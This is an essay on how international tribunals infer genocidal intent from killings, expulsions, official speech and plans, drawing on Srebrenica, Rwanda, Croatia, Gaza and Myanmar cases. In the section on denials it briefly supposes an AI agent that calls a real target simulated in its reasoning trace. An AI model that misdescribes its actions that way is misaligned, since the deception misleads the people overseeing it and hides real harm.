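The Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, a Muslim enclave under United Nations protection, on 11 July 1995. Thousands of people fled to a base of Dutch peacekeepers at nearby Potočari. The ICTY's fullest trial about what happened next was of seven Bosnian Serb army and police officers, including Vujadin Popović, the Drina Corps's chief of security. According to the tribunal's *Judgement Summary for Popović et al* (2010), the decision to separate the men at Potočari and execute them had been made by the morning of 12 July.

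That day about 50 buses arrived, and soldiers and police began separating men and boys aged 15 to 65 from everyone else. Separation alone could have had an ordinary purpose, such as screening for war criminals. But the soldiers took the men's passports and identity papers and eventually burned them. They also stopped Dutch peacekeepers from recording names, and did not record the names of the men they captured from the column. An army that meant to screen or exchange prisoners would have needed to know who they were.

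By 13 July Bosnian Serb forces held about 6,000 prisoners around the town of Bratunac. At a warehouse in Kravica, a prisoner seized a weapon and killed a guard, and the guards shot what appears to have been a busload of men. Reprisal might explain those first deaths, but not why the forces outside kept firing into the building and throwing grenades through the night, until they had killed at least 1,000 people.

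Over the next few days, soldiers drove prisoners to schools and other public buildings around Zvornik and held them there with little or no food or water. They then took them to a nearby field, dam, gravel pit or farm and shot them. At some of these sites, digging machines were there before the shooting ended. In September and October, the army dug up many of the bodies and moved them to other graves, with help from civilian authorities.

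The reburials made it difficult to count the dead, because excavators had torn bodies apart and one man's remains could lie in several graves. Forensic scientists compared DNA from the bones with blood samples from relatives to identify remains and avoid counting the same person twice. They also used soil, shell casings and other debris to link the later graves to the execution sites. Blindfolds and bound wrists helped to show that the victims were prisoners and had not died fighting in the column. Demographers checked lists of the missing against the 1991 census and post-war voter registers, in case someone reported missing had turned up alive.

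The trial judges found from this evidence that the executions had killed at least 5,336 identified people. Because the evidence was incomplete, they thought the real number could be as high as 7,826. Three of the defendants challenged the total on appeal, and the Appeals Chamber dismissed every challenge.

The removal of the women and children is harder to interpret because, taken alone, it looks like expulsion. By the evening of 13 July, Bosnian Serb forces had bused between 20,000 and 30,000 people to territory held by the Bosnian army. But intent to destroy part of a group is enough for genocide, and the prosecution's case in the ICTY's Krstić appeal was limited to a part of the Bosnian Muslims. A community that has lost nearly all its men and been driven off its land will struggle to re-form. The ICJ, too, based its finding of genocide on the combination of killing the men and expelling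 everyone else.

The appeal judges in Krstić suggested that the army spared the women and children because their deaths would have been harder to hide or to pass off as a military operation. This is plausible, but it assumes the intent that the prosecution had to prove. The evidence of intent therefore has to come mainly from the killing of the men. The trial judges in Popović saw a "plain intention" to eliminate every Muslim male who was captured or surrendered. Together with the scale and organisation of the killings and the pursuit of the victims, this persuaded them beyond reasonable doubt that the crime was genocide.

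According to the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Popović et al* (2015), one defendant countered that Bosnian Serb forces had let much of the column through their lines and had exchanged prisoners later in July. The Appeals Chamber found no error in how the trial judges had dealt with either fact. The column's passage is weak evidence of what senior officers wanted, because Vinko Pandurević, the local brigade commander, had opened the corridor on 16 July against his superiors' orders.

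### The Bosnian municipalities

Bosnian Serb forces had begun taking over towns and villages across Bosnia three years earlier. They killed Muslims and Croats, held thousands in camps where guards beat, raped and murdered prisoners, and drove far more people from their homes. Prosecutors charged several leaders with genocide for these crimes. Radoslav Brđanin led the crisis staff, a kind of emergency government, in the north-western region of Krajina. Milomir Stakić led the one in the town of Prijedor. Karadžić was the Bosnian Serb president, and Mladić commanded the army.

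The tribunal convicted all four defendants of other grave crimes, and it convicted Karadžić and Mladić of genocide at Srebrenica, but it convicted none of the four of genocide in the municipalities.

In Brđanin's case the judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had killed at least 1,669 Muslim and Croat non-combatants in the region. But those forces controlled the territory and had enough transport to move tens of thousands of people out of it. The judges reasoned that the forces could have used the same resources to destroy the Muslims and Croats there if that had been the aim. Stakić's trial judges similarly compared the roughly 23,000 people who had registered to leave Prijedor or left in organised convoys with the number killed, which probably did not exceed 3,000.

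The remaining possible inference was that the leaders wanted territory without Muslims or Croats, and that their forces used murder and the camps to expel them. The ICJ reasoned similarly in Croatia's case, where it considered what opportunity the Serb forces had had to destroy the Croat population.

One weakness of this reasoning is that perpetrators who could have killed more people may have held back because journalists were watching or because they feared foreign intervention. The law also does not require them to use the most efficient method. Comparing deaths with expulsions is not decisive either. At Srebrenica, the army also expelled about three times as many people as it killed. The ratio in Prijedor was nearly eight to one, but no rule sets the point between three and eight at which the inference should change.

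The treatment of captives distinguishes the two cases better. At Srebrenica the army set out to kill every man it caught. In the camps around Prijedor, guards killed a great many prisoners, but most survived, and the authorities later released or transferred them. That outcome is much more likely if the camps existed to terrorise a population into leaving than if their purpose was to kill everyone in them.

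Different judges do not fully explain the different outcomes. Carmel Agius presided over both the Popović trial and the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Radoslav Brdanin* (2004). O-Gon Kwon, another of the Popović judges, later read out the ICTY's *Trial Judgement Summary for Radovan Karadžić* (2016).

In 2012, after the prosecution had presented its evidence against Karadžić, the trial judges dismissed the charge of genocide in the municipalities. The Appeals Chamber restored it in 2013 because judges deciding whether to dismiss a charge at that stage must take the prosecution's evidence at its strongest. After hearing the whole case, the trial judges again found genocidal intent in the municipalities unproven. The prosecution had also appealed against Stakić's acquittal, but the appeal judges let it stand. ICTY appeal judges correct only legal errors that invalidate a decision and factual errors that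 cause a miscarriage of justice.

Mladić's acquittal on this charge had a different basis. In 2017 a majority of his trial judges accepted that some perpetrators in several municipalities outside Srebrenica intended to destroy the Muslims living there, not only to expel them. But the crime requires intent to destroy a substantial part of the group, and the judges considered the Muslims of each municipality too small a part of the Bosnian Muslim people to qualify.

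### Drago Nikolić

A court can be certain that an operation was genocidal and still doubt whether a man who worked hard to carry it out had genocidal intent. Drago Nikolić, a second lieutenant, was chief of security in the Zvornik Brigade. On the evening of 13 July 1995, Popović told him that prisoners were coming from Bratunac to be killed and asked for his help. Nikolić arranged to be released from his post so that he could help.

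He spent much of the next day at a school in Orahovac where soldiers were holding prisoners, and he gave directions at the execution site. He also ordered a battalion to secure prisoners at another school, knowing that they would be executed. On 15 July he helped organise the detention and killing of prisoners from a third school. The trial judges called his contribution "persistent and determined".

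The judges also traced what he knew. At first he had only sparse information about a plan to murder on a large scale. By the end of 14 July, after dealing with Popović and with Ljubiša Beara, the army's most senior security officer, and seeing Orahovac for himself, he knew that the killing had a genocidal purpose, and he carried on. But the judges were not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that he shared that purpose, because they could not rule out that he was a junior officer so devoted to the security service that he would carry out any task it gave him. They convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide, as the Appeals Chamber had done with Krstić, and sentenced him to 35 years in prison.

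The judges relied on the same evidence about the operation when they convicted Popović and Beara of committing genocide. They inferred Popović's intent from his "robust participation" once he knew the aim, which sounds a lot like what Nikolić did. But they had other reasons to distinguish Popović from Nikolić. Popović knew of the plan from the start, was present at all but one of the major killing sites, and had told another officer, using a slur for Muslims, that they all had to be killed. Beara was senior enough to shape the operation and became, in the judges' view, "a driving force" behind it.

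Rank matters here because it suggests how much choice an officer had. A subordinate ordered to find guards and trucks is about equally likely to do so diligently whether he wants the victims' people destroyed or wants to please his superiors. A senior officer who decides how the killing will proceed, and keeps finding new ways to speed it up, reveals more about what he wants. Still, Nikolić had some choice too, and reasonable judges could have decided his case the other way. When the prosecution appealed, appeal judge Mandiaye Niang disagreed with the decision to uphold the finding on Nikolić's intent.

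### Whether the lists encourage counting

A lawyer preparing a genocide case can work from a checklist, such as the one published by the Case Matrix Network. Its numbered entries include the scale of the attack, the number of victims, the consistency of the weapons and the systematic disposal of bodies. All four could also be present in a brutal campaign of expulsion. The first two overlap so much that a judge who simply counted entries would count nearly the same fact twice.

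The municipalities cases are some evidence that judges do not infer intent by counting factors. Large-scale killing, systematic selection of victims by group, repeated methods and derogatory language were all present in Bosnia in 1992, so a court that counted factors would probably have convicted the defendants of genocide. The judges instead asked whether the facts were what they would expect from people who wanted only to expel the targeted groups, and decided that they were.

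The lists of factors were less risky to use in the Rwandan cases that produced them. In 1994 the killers set up roadblocks to catch fleeing Tutsi, so expulsion was not a serious alternative explanation of their aim. Kayishema and Ruzindana relied on alibis, and the main dispute at their trial was whether they had taken part in the massacres. The scale of the killing and the selection of victims could show that the massacres were genocidal, because the court did not have to distinguish them from a violent deportation. Courts in the Bosnian cases did have to make that distinction, and the same factors are a poor basis for it.

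Some of the most useful facts about Srebrenica do not appear on any of the three lists. The burned identity papers are evidence against the explanation that the men were being held for screening or prisoner exchange, and the waiting excavators show that someone had planned to bury bodies. A judge can see why these facts matter only with a particular rival explanation in mind, and a general list cannot supply one for every case.

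In Nikolić's appeal, the most direct test of the objection, the prosecution argued that the trial judges had failed to apply "nine accepted factors" for inferring genocidal intent. The Appeals Chamber rejected the challenge, rightly if the factors mostly described the operation. The number of dead and the organisation of the killings are good evidence about the people who planned them. But both would have been the same whether Nikolić wanted to destroy the Muslims of eastern Bosnia or was only obeying orders, so their likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1.

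The Rwanda tribunal had already warned against inferring a person's intent too quickly from a wider operation. The Akayesu judges allowed intent to be inferred from crimes that other people had committed. But in a 2001 judgment on another mayor, Ignace Bagilishema, the judges wrote that they must balance such context against what the accused himself did. Human Rights Watch's *Genocide (Article 2)* quotes the judgment, which held that intent should be clear above all from the accused's own words and deeds.

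The same discipline applies to evidence in the defendant's favour. Ten wounded Muslim prisoners stayed alive while in Nikolić's custody, and his trial judges counted this as a sign that he lacked genocidal intent. The Appeals Chamber called this an error because nothing showed that he had played any part in keeping them alive, though the error did not change the result.

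## Official speech as evidence of intent

A leader's words can reveal intent when conduct fits more than one purpose. Burned villages are consistent with a plan to expel people or a plan to kill them, but leaders would probably give different orders for each. However, officials exaggerate and lie, and many who talk about a war have no say in how the army fights it.

No treaty tells judges how to weigh a statement. In the leading cases, the weight they gave to words depended largely on six questions:

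- Who spoke? The words are evidence of the speaker's own intent, and of an army's or a state's only if the speaker helped to direct it.
- What authority did the speaker have over the acts? A defence minister can order a siege, while a backbench politician can only demand one.
- Who was listening? Leaders may be franker with their generals than with foreign journalists.
- How close in time were the words to the acts? A threat made on the eve of an attack is better evidence about that attack than one made ten years earlier.
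- What did the words mean to the people who heard them? A slur or a religious reference can be clear to its audience and obscure to a foreign judge.
- Did subordinates act on them? If troops respond to a vague order by shooting prisoners and their commander does not object, the order was probably not vague to them.

### The Rwandan media case

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) was a private radio station whose broadcasts attacked the Tutsi before and during the 1994 genocide. The ICTR tried two of its founders, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, together with Hassan Ngeze, who owned and edited the newspaper *Kangura*. Barayagwiza also led the CDR, a Hutu extremist party.

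RTLM often spoke of the Inkotanyi, a name for the mainly Tutsi rebels who were fighting the government, so the defendants could say that the station had attacked an enemy army. The trial judgment, the ICTR's *Prosecutor v. Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza and Hassan Ngeze* (2003), includes a broadcast of 4 June 1994 that makes that defence hard to believe. The presenter called for the extermination of the Inkotanyi because "they belong to one ethnic group", and told listeners to look at a person's height and small nose. These features cannot show that someone is a rebel, so the presenter was describing the Tutsi.

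The judges called the editorial policies of the station and the newspaper "conclusive evidence of genocidal intent". Because an editorial policy is not the same as one man's state of mind, they also examined each defendant's own statements. On 25 April 1994, almost three weeks into the mass killing, Nahimana said in an interview on Radio Rwanda that he was happy RTLM had helped to awaken the majority people, meaning the Hutu. In June, Ngeze went on Radio Rwanda and warned listeners not to kill Hutu by mistake instead of Tutsi.

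Barayagwiza used the slogan *tubatsembatsembe*, "let's exterminate them", at public meetings. The slogan does not name anyone, and the judges relied on people who had heard it and understood "them" to mean the Tutsi. According to the ICTR judgment, one witness testified that Barayagwiza used a form of the word at a rally in 1992 and that it meant "kill the Tutsi", but Nahimana, who was also there, denied that anyone had used the slogan.

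Judges who do not speak the language depend on translators and on whoever chose what to translate. Nahimana argued on appeal that the trial judges had distorted his April interview, partly in how they treated the Kinyarwanda verb *gufatanya*. He also complained that the end of the interview was missing. Ngeze complained that the tribunal had not translated every issue of *Kangura*. Both complaints matter because leaving out a passage can change the meaning of what remains.

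Nahimana also said that RTLM's board did not intervene with individual journalists. The trial judges answered that he and Barayagwiza controlled the company and were responsible for its editorial policy. There was less evidence of his involvement after 6 April 1994, when the massacres began. But he had once got the station to stop attacking the United Nations peacekeepers and their commander, General Roméo Dallaire, and the judges took this as proof that he could have stopped other broadcasts.

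Ngeze's best evidence was that he had hidden Tutsi in his house and smuggled some of them over the border in oil drums. The judges accepted this, but not his claim to have saved more than 1,000 people. They thought that he had helped a small circle, mainly relatives and fellow Muslims, and that saving Tutsi he knew did not negate an intent to destroy the Tutsi as a group.

### Intent and incitement

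The Genocide Convention makes direct and public incitement to commit genocide a separate crime, so the same speech can be both evidence of intent and a crime in itself.

| Role of the speech | What the prosecutor must show | Must anyone act on it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of intent | The words reveal what the speaker wanted, whether spoken in public or in private | No, but a charge of genocide still requires a genocidal act |
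| Instigating genocide | The words contributed substantially to genocidal acts by other people | Yes |
| Direct and public incitement | The speaker publicly and directly called for genocide, and intended it | No |

The trial judges convicted Nahimana of genocide for using RTLM to instigate the killing of Tutsi. The ICTR Appeals Chamber reversed that conviction in *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor* (2007), but upheld one for incitement because he had failed as a superior to stop the broadcasts after 6 April 1994. It cut his life sentence to 30 years, as the Hirondelle news agency reported in *UN Court Slashes Sentences on Media Bosses* (2007). Barayagwiza and Ngeze remained guilty of genocide for their personal part in the violence, including at roadblocks.

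A statement made too early to be prosecuted can still be evidence of intent. The ICTR could convict people only for crimes committed in 1994, but as *The Appeal Chamber Shows the Deficiencies and the Weaknesses* (2007) explains, judges could use earlier events to understand the context. An article from 1991 could therefore help to show what its author wanted in 1994, even though it could not be the basis of a conviction for incitement.

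A speaker's authority matters much less for incitement than for proving what an army or a state intended. The Nuremberg judges convicted Julius Streicher, who published the antisemitic weekly *Der Stürmer*, of crimes against humanity for inciting the murder of Jews, even though he was outside Hitler's inner circle and had no part in making policy. Their judgment does not explicitly link his articles to any particular murder. The articles are good evidence of what Streicher wanted, but a prosecutor trying to prove the German government's intent would look for statements by someone who gave orders.

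This separation also protects speech to some extent, since a court can use an ugly article as evidence without criminalizing it. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* notes concerns that parts of the 2003 judgment expanded incitement at the expense of free expression. In the Myanmar case, the International Court of Justice treated anti-Rohingya hate speech as part of the context for intent but rejected the separate incitement claim.

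### Karadžić and the "goods"

Incitement has to be public, but leaders have good reason to discuss a massacre in private and in code. According to SENSE, Radovan Karadžić spoke by telephone at 8 p.m. on 13 July 1995 with Miroslav Deronjić, whom he had appointed civilian commissioner for Srebrenica, with an intermediary relaying Karadžić's side. In an excerpt published by Kosovo 2.0, a magazine based in Pristina, Deronjić said that he had about two thousand so far. The intermediary replied that the president wanted "all the goods" in the warehouses by twelve the next day, then added that he meant warehouses somewhere else.

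Karadžić's trial judges concluded that the "goods" were the Muslim prisoners in Bratunac and that he was ordering their transfer to the Zvornik area. They dated his genocidal intent from this conversation, which in their view showed that he and the military commanders were by then deciding "where — not whether" to kill the prisoners.

The identification of the "goods" as prisoners is convincing. Bosnian Serb forces held thousands of prisoners around Bratunac that evening, soldiers then took them to Zvornik as ordered in the message, and nobody has identified anything else numbering two thousand that Deronjić might have meant. Karadžić's authority is also clear, since he was president and supreme commander of the armed forces.

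It is harder to show that Karadžić was ordering the prisoners' deaths. The decoded message literally concerns where to hold them, and armies also use code on open telephone lines for lawful business. Karadžić's lawyers made this objection in the *Karadzic Notice of Appeal* (2016), criticizing "debatable inferences" from a "cryptic intercepted conversation". A commentary published by Peščanik, a Serbian website, also found no conclusive proof that Karadžić knew of the killings as they happened.

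The judges therefore had to read the conversation with other evidence. The killing had already begun that day, and they stressed that Karadžić was the only person in the Bosnian Serb republic with the power to stop it. Karadžić sent an instruction that his subordinates carried out, whereas Krstić had only received a request in the call about "3,500 parcels". In 2019, appeal judges upheld Karadžić's conviction for genocide at Srebrenica and increased his sentence from 40 years to life.

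### The Brioni transcript

On 31 July 1995 President Franjo Tudjman of Croatia met his top military leaders on the island of Brioni to plan Operation Storm, an attack to retake the Krajina region from Croatian Serb rebels. Somebody recorded the meeting, so when Serbia accused Croatia of genocide, it had a nearly complete transcript of the head of state talking privately to his generals a few days before the operation, evidence that prosecutors almost never get.

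In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the International Court of Justice examined passages that Serbia had selected. In the most striking, Tudjman said that Croatia had to inflict such blows that the Serbs would "to all practical purposes disappear". He immediately explained that the areas his army did not take at once must capitulate within days. The court thought the whole sentence described a military objective, because capitulation implied that the Serbs would survive.

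Tudjman also said that with enough ammunition he would favour "destroying everything by shelling" before advancing. The generals were discussing how to conserve scarce ammunition, and the court did not treat the remark as a plan to destroy the Krajina Serbs. His son Miroslav said "we will clear the entire area". The judges found this ambiguous even in context, so it did not help Serbia.

The passages about escape routes weakened Serbia's case. Tudjman wanted civilians to have a way out because the Serb army would follow them. General Ante Gotovina expected that, if the pressure continued, only people who could not leave would remain. A leader who wants to destroy a population has little reason to care whether it can escape. The court accepted at most that Croatia's leaders expected most Serbs to flee, were satisfied with that and wanted to encourage it, which would have been a plan to expel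 them rather than destroy them.

The evidence had almost none of the usual weaknesses of speech evidence, because the speakers commanded the army, were talking in private, and acted within days. Serbia lost because the court did not accept its interpretation of their words.

ICTY judges disagreed sharply about the same transcript in Gotovina's criminal case. The trial judges treated parts of it, together with shelling they believed was unlawful, as evidence of a plan to expel the Serbs. The Appeals Chamber rejected the finding that the shelling was unlawful. Without that finding, it thought the leaders might have been discussing lawful ways to help civilians leave a battle zone temporarily. Judge Fausto Pocar, in a dissent quoted by SENSE, called such suggestions "simply grotesque".

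The remarks about Serb civilians are hard to read as concern for their safety. But the dispute was about expulsion, and even the trial judges had found no intent to physically destroy the Krajina Serbs.

### Statements about Gaza

South Africa brought a case against Israel at the ICJ in December 2023, accusing it of genocide in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October. Its application contained pages of statements by Israeli ministers, officers and soldiers. On 26 January 2024 the court ordered provisional measures and quoted three senior officials. Defence Minister Yoav Gallant had announced a "complete siege" and told troops that he had released all restraints and that they were fighting "human animals". President Isaac Herzog had said that "an entire nation" was responsible. Israel Katz, then energy minister, had written that Gaza's civilians would not receive a drop of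 water "until they leave the world".

In its order, the court held only that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed were plausible. It did not decide whether Israel had genocidal intent. Among other measures, it told Israel to prevent and punish direct and public incitement to genocide. Sixteen of the 17 judges supported that measure, including Aharon Barak, whom Israel had appointed. Judge Georg Nolte explained that he voted for the measures because of the risk created by officials' statements, although he was not persuaded that the military operation itself was plausibly genocidal.

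At the January hearings, Israel's counsel Malcolm Shaw called the statements random quotes that did not reflect government policy. He said the court should look at the decisions of the war cabinet and the ministerial committee on national security, which ran the war. His objection is fair for some of the speakers. Heritage minister Amihai Eliyahu had said a nuclear strike on Gaza was one option, but he had no part in directing the war, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu suspended him from cabinet meetings. Herzog's office is largely ceremonial, and in the same remarks he said Israel was following international law.

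Shaw's argument is not enough to dismiss Gallant's words, because Gallant had authority over the army, was speaking to soldiers about to fight, and had ordered the siege he described. The dispute is about whom he meant by "human animals." He spoke of "the ISIS of Gaza" and promised there would be no Hamas, which supports Israel's reading that he meant Hamas fighters. But a siege that cuts off food and electricity affects everyone in Gaza, so his order is more troubling evidence than the insult.

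When Netanyahu told Israelis to remember what Amalek had done to them, he used an idiom whose meaning is disputed. In the Bible, Amalek is a people that attacks the Israelites, and in one passage God commands King Saul to kill all of them, including infants. South Africa took the reference as a call to destroy, and at the hearing it played a video of soldiers chanting about Amalek and saying that there were no uninvolved civilians. Netanyahu's office replied that Jews have long used the phrase to commemorate atrocities against them, and that it appears on a Holocaust memorial in The Hague. The video is stronger evidence of how some soldiers understood the war than of what Netanyahu meant, unless he knew how they understood him and did not correct them.

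In September 2025 a United Nations Commission of Inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Its chair, Navi Pillay, had presided over the Rwandan media trial. The Commission treated statements by Israeli leaders as direct evidence of genocidal intent, and found that such intent was also the only reasonable inference from the pattern of conduct. It separately concluded that Herzog, Netanyahu and Gallant had incited genocide. Israel's foreign ministry rejected the report as "distorted and false", accused the Commission's members of serving as Hamas proxies and repeating Hamas's falsehoods, and called for the Commission to be abolished.

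The Commission is not a court, and its findings do not bind the ICJ. It makes findings on reasonable grounds, a lower standard than the one the ICJ applies to genocide. Judges also have to decide whether Gallant and the others were talking about Hamas or about Palestinians in Gaza before they can treat the statements as direct evidence.

The ICJ will not decide soon. Israel filed its written defence on 12 March 2026, and South Africa has until 22 November 2027 to reply, according to the South African newspaper The Citizen (2026). Israel then has until 22 May 2029 to respond. The Jerusalem Post puts the defence at about 1,000 pages and expects no further hearings before late 2029. By September 2026, South Africa had also sent the court evidence that it says shows Israel disobeying the provisional orders, according to Amnesty International in *South Africa ICJ Submission Must Spur States to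 Press Israel* (allAfrica, 2026).

The Myanmar judgment may affect how the court treats Israel's argument that it was fighting Hamas in self-defence. Like Klamberg, Marco Longobardo, a legal expert quoted in Anadolu's *Myanmar genocide ruling offers ‘blueprint’ for South Africa’s case against Israel* (2026), says that genocidal intent can coexist with another aim, such as winning a war. On that view, a statement about defeating Hamas would help Israel less, but it would not become evidence of an intent to destroy Palestinians.

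The judges will have difficulty with wartime exaggeration whichever way they rule. After a massacre of their own citizens, leaders who do not intend genocide may still promise to wipe out the enemy. If many of them do, such a promise is only weak evidence of genocidal intent, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Specific instructions are better evidence, because a leader who is only venting anger has no need to say which supplies to cut off.

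### Denials and assurances

A leader accused of genocide will deny it whether or not he is guilty, so a bare denial is weak evidence. An admission is stronger evidence because people rarely invent things that damage their own side. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States, the ICJ said that statements by senior political figures are particularly valuable as evidence when they acknowledge facts unfavourable to their own state.

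Judges compare a denial with what the speaker did and knew. In October 2015 Karadžić said he knew of nobody in the Serb leadership who had wanted to harm Muslims or Croats, as quoted in International Business Times' *Radovan Karadzic Trial Update* (2016). His Directive 7 contradicts that denial, even if it was meant only to drive people out. Streicher told the Nuremberg judges that he had known nothing of mass executions, but they found that he had continually received information about the killing of Jews.

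The Rwandan trial judges likewise did not accept Nahimana's claim that he was not responsible for RTLM after 6 April 1994. They called it "too facile", since he had publicly praised the station's work on 25 April. But a defendant's false denial does not prove the charge, as the appeal judges in Krstić's case recognised. When an AI agent describes a real target as simulated in its reasoning trace, investigators need to compare that description with its actions in the same way.

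Assurances made before an atrocity can mislead in the same way. On 12 July 1995 Mladić told the crowd at Potočari, in front of television cameras, that they had nothing to fear, while his soldiers handed out sweets. The decision to kill the men had been made by that morning. A public promise to protect civilians is better evidence of intent if the leader also ordered the troops to protect them and punished those who disobeyed.

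A denial can also be true. Hans Fritzsche, a broadcaster who ran the radio section of Nazi Germany's propaganda ministry, testified at Nuremberg that he had refused requests to stir up hatred and had twice tried to ban *Der Stürmer*. The judges acquitted him, finding that he had passed on directives without controlling propaganda policy. They also found that he had sometimes broadcast false news, but that nobody had proved he knew it was false.

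## Proving intent without a written plan, and deciding whose intent it was

Leaders who publicly deny an atrocity seldom leave a written plan for it, and the law of genocide does not require one. In their 1999 judgment convicting Kayishema and Ruzindana, the ICTR judges held that a specific plan to destroy the group is not an element of the crime, so prosecutors do not have to prove one (para. 94). They added that genocide is hard to carry out without a plan or organisation, and that a plan is strong evidence of intent. The ICTY Appeals Chamber took the same position in its 2001 Jelisić judgment (para. 48).

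A plan is only evidence of intent, not an element of the crime, so a prosecutor can succeed without proving one if other evidence makes the accused's purpose clear. But proving a plan does not prove that everyone who helped to carry it out shared the intent behind it, as Drago Nikolić's case showed.

### The camp killer in Brčko

Goran Jelisić, who called himself the "Serbian Adolf", was a 23-year-old farm mechanic when he came to Brčko in May 1992. At the Luka camp he picked out detainees for interrogation, beat them, and often shot them, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Goran Jelisić*. He pleaded guilty to 12 murders and other crimes, so he was tried only for genocide.

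The ICTY trial judges considered whether Goran Jelisić was guilty of carrying out other people's plan to destroy the Muslims of Brčko or of acting on his own. They were not sure that such a plan existed, and they thought he might have exceeded whatever powers his superiors had given him. Witnesses said he did as he pleased, and one had heard him tell a guard to stop mistreating detainees.

The judges accepted that, in theory, he might instead have set out to destroy the group on his own. The drafters of the Genocide Convention had left premeditation out of the definition, and the judges inferred that the definition did not require an organisation either. But they warned that one person's genocidal intent would be very difficult to prove if the crimes were not widespread and no organisation backed them.

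Jelisić's words fitted the genocide charge. He told detainees that 70% of them would be killed and the rest beaten, and said he wanted to sterilise Muslim women. However, witnesses' accounts of his boasts are inconsistent. He reportedly called one man his sixty-eighth victim on 8 May, claimed 150 killings on 11 May, and announced his "eighty-third case" on 15 May. If he invented numbers to terrify prisoners, he may also have exaggerated what he intended to do to them.

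He treated individual prisoners erratically. He released some whom he had beaten, and he made a prominent Muslim play Russian roulette and then gave him a pass to leave the camp. The judges saw him as an immature, opportunistic person who had suddenly acquired authority and enjoyed the power of life and death. In October 1999, after the prosecution had presented its evidence, they acquitted him of genocide.

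The Appeals Chamber held that the trial judges should have asked whether a reasonable court could convict on the prosecution's evidence, not whether they themselves were convinced. That was the correct test because the trial was only halfway through, as in Karadžić's case.

The ICTY appeal judges also criticised how the trial judges had used the psychiatric evidence. Experts had written the reports to determine whether Jelisić was fit to stand trial, not what he had intended at Luka. A narcissistic and disturbed man can still intend to destroy a group, and the trial judges had found him capable of choosing victims because they were Muslims. The appeal judges thought a reasonable court could treat the releases as "aberrations in an otherwise relentless campaign".

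The criticism of the psychiatric evidence is convincing, but Jelisić's release of some prisoners is harder to dismiss. A man who enjoys deciding who lives would probably spare some prisoners on a whim, and also kill, boast and terrorise. That explanation fits most of what Jelisić did, but it fits less well with the evidence that he worked from lists of prominent Muslims, which suggests a more deliberate purpose. However, somebody else may have written the lists, and the purpose may have been theirs.

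The Appeals Chamber declined to order a retrial because Jelisić had already admitted the killings and was serving 40 years for them, he had not caused the mistake, and the tribunal had limited resources. Judges Shahabuddeen and Wald dissented on this point, while Judge Pocar disagreed with the criticism of the acquittal. No court decided whether Jelisić meant to destroy the Muslims of Brčko.

### The ICC's contextual element

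IWPR's *Jelisic Appeal Judgement* described the ruling on plans as particularly important for future genocide trials. The ICC has since taken a narrower approach. Its member states adopted the *Elements of Crimes* in 2002 to help judges apply the Rome Statute. For genocide, the *Elements* require that the act took place in the context of "a manifest pattern of similar conduct" against the group, or could itself have destroyed the group.

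Under this rule, a soldier who kills one villager during a nationwide massacre can be guilty of genocide if he has the necessary intent, and so can someone who acts alone with a biological weapon capable of wiping out the group. But a man who acts alone and shoots one person cannot be guilty of genocide, even if he hopes to exterminate that person's people. Jelisić would probably have met the requirement, because Serb forces were killing Muslims in many other places at the time.

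The best argument for the limit is that a lone gunman could not realistically destroy a people. Treating his crime as genocide would put it in the same category as Srebrenica, even though national courts can already punish it severely as murder. The limit also protects against convictions based mainly on boasts. In the first al-Bashir warrant decision, the ICC majority read the limit as requiring a concrete threat to the group's existence.

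The main objection is that the Genocide Convention contains no such requirement. In Krstić's case, the ICTY Appeals Chamber held that customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, did not require it either at the time of the Srebrenica killings. The Convention also does not require the perpetrator to have much chance of success.

Another objection is that requiring a pattern may exclude the people who kill first, before any pattern exists. The *Elements of Crimes* partly answers this by counting the initial acts in an emerging pattern. But if someone stops the campaign after the first murders, a pattern may not emerge, and even the clearest confession of genocidal intent would not make up for its absence.

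The limit makes more sense as a rule about which cases an international court should hear than as part of the definition of genocide. A pattern is useful evidence when a killer's purpose is in doubt, but requiring one when his purpose is certain makes his guilt depend on what other people did.

### Reconstructing an organisation

When prosecutors have no written plan as evidence, they often start with the resources used in the violence. The Case Matrix Network checklist includes evidence that the accused supplied weapons, gendarmes or transport. This evidence is useful because somebody usually had to authorise those resources. For example, investigators can ask a truck's driver, owner and fuel supplier who gave the instructions.

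A refrigerated truck regularly came to Luka to collect 10 to 20 bodies a day. Jelisić may have chosen his victims himself, but somebody else was providing the truck. The truck is good evidence that other people knew of the killings and were helping to deal with the bodies. It is much weaker evidence that they wanted the Muslims of Brčko destroyed, since people killing prisoners to terrify the town would also have had to remove the corpses.

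Investigators can reconstruct orders from what subordinates did. If three units that do not report to one another change their behaviour on the same evening, the instruction probably came from a commander above all three. Timing can also show preparation, as it did with the excavators waiting near Srebrenica.

Shared methods are most useful as evidence of a plan when they are too specific for soldiers to have come up with independently. Many armies burn houses, so burned houses in two districts may not have a common cause. The evidence is stronger if units in both districts separate the men, take away their papers and give the same false explanation.

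In its Myanmar judgment, the International Court of Justice built such a comparison by first examining attacks on three villages in detail and on seven other places more briefly. It then assessed what the operations had in common, including sexual violence, attacks on children and people fleeing, and the replacement of destroyed villages with new infrastructure. Starting with individual villages makes it harder to mistake a few notorious incidents for a pattern.

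According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, The Gambia argued that the attacks were "carefully coordinated and calibrated", and that the court should deduce genocidal intent from their scale, nature, gravity and choice of victims. Even with proof of coordination, the judges still had to decide the purpose of the army's policy.

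### Bagosora and the preparations for 1994

The trial of Théoneste Bagosora shows that a court can find a great deal of preparation without finding a plan for genocide. Bagosora, a retired colonel, ran the office of Rwanda's defence minister. Prosecutors at the ICTR charged him and three other senior officers with conspiracy to commit genocide. Conspiracy, an agreement between two or more people to commit genocide, is a separate crime under the Genocide Convention.

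The prosecution argued that the planning had begun in late 1990. It pointed to the arming and training of civilian militias, lists of names, and secret groups within the regime. It also cited a military commission, chaired by Bagosora, that had described the enemy largely in ethnic terms. After unknown attackers shot down President Juvénal Habyarimana's plane on 6 April 1994, the killing began within hours, which suggested that someone had prepared for it.

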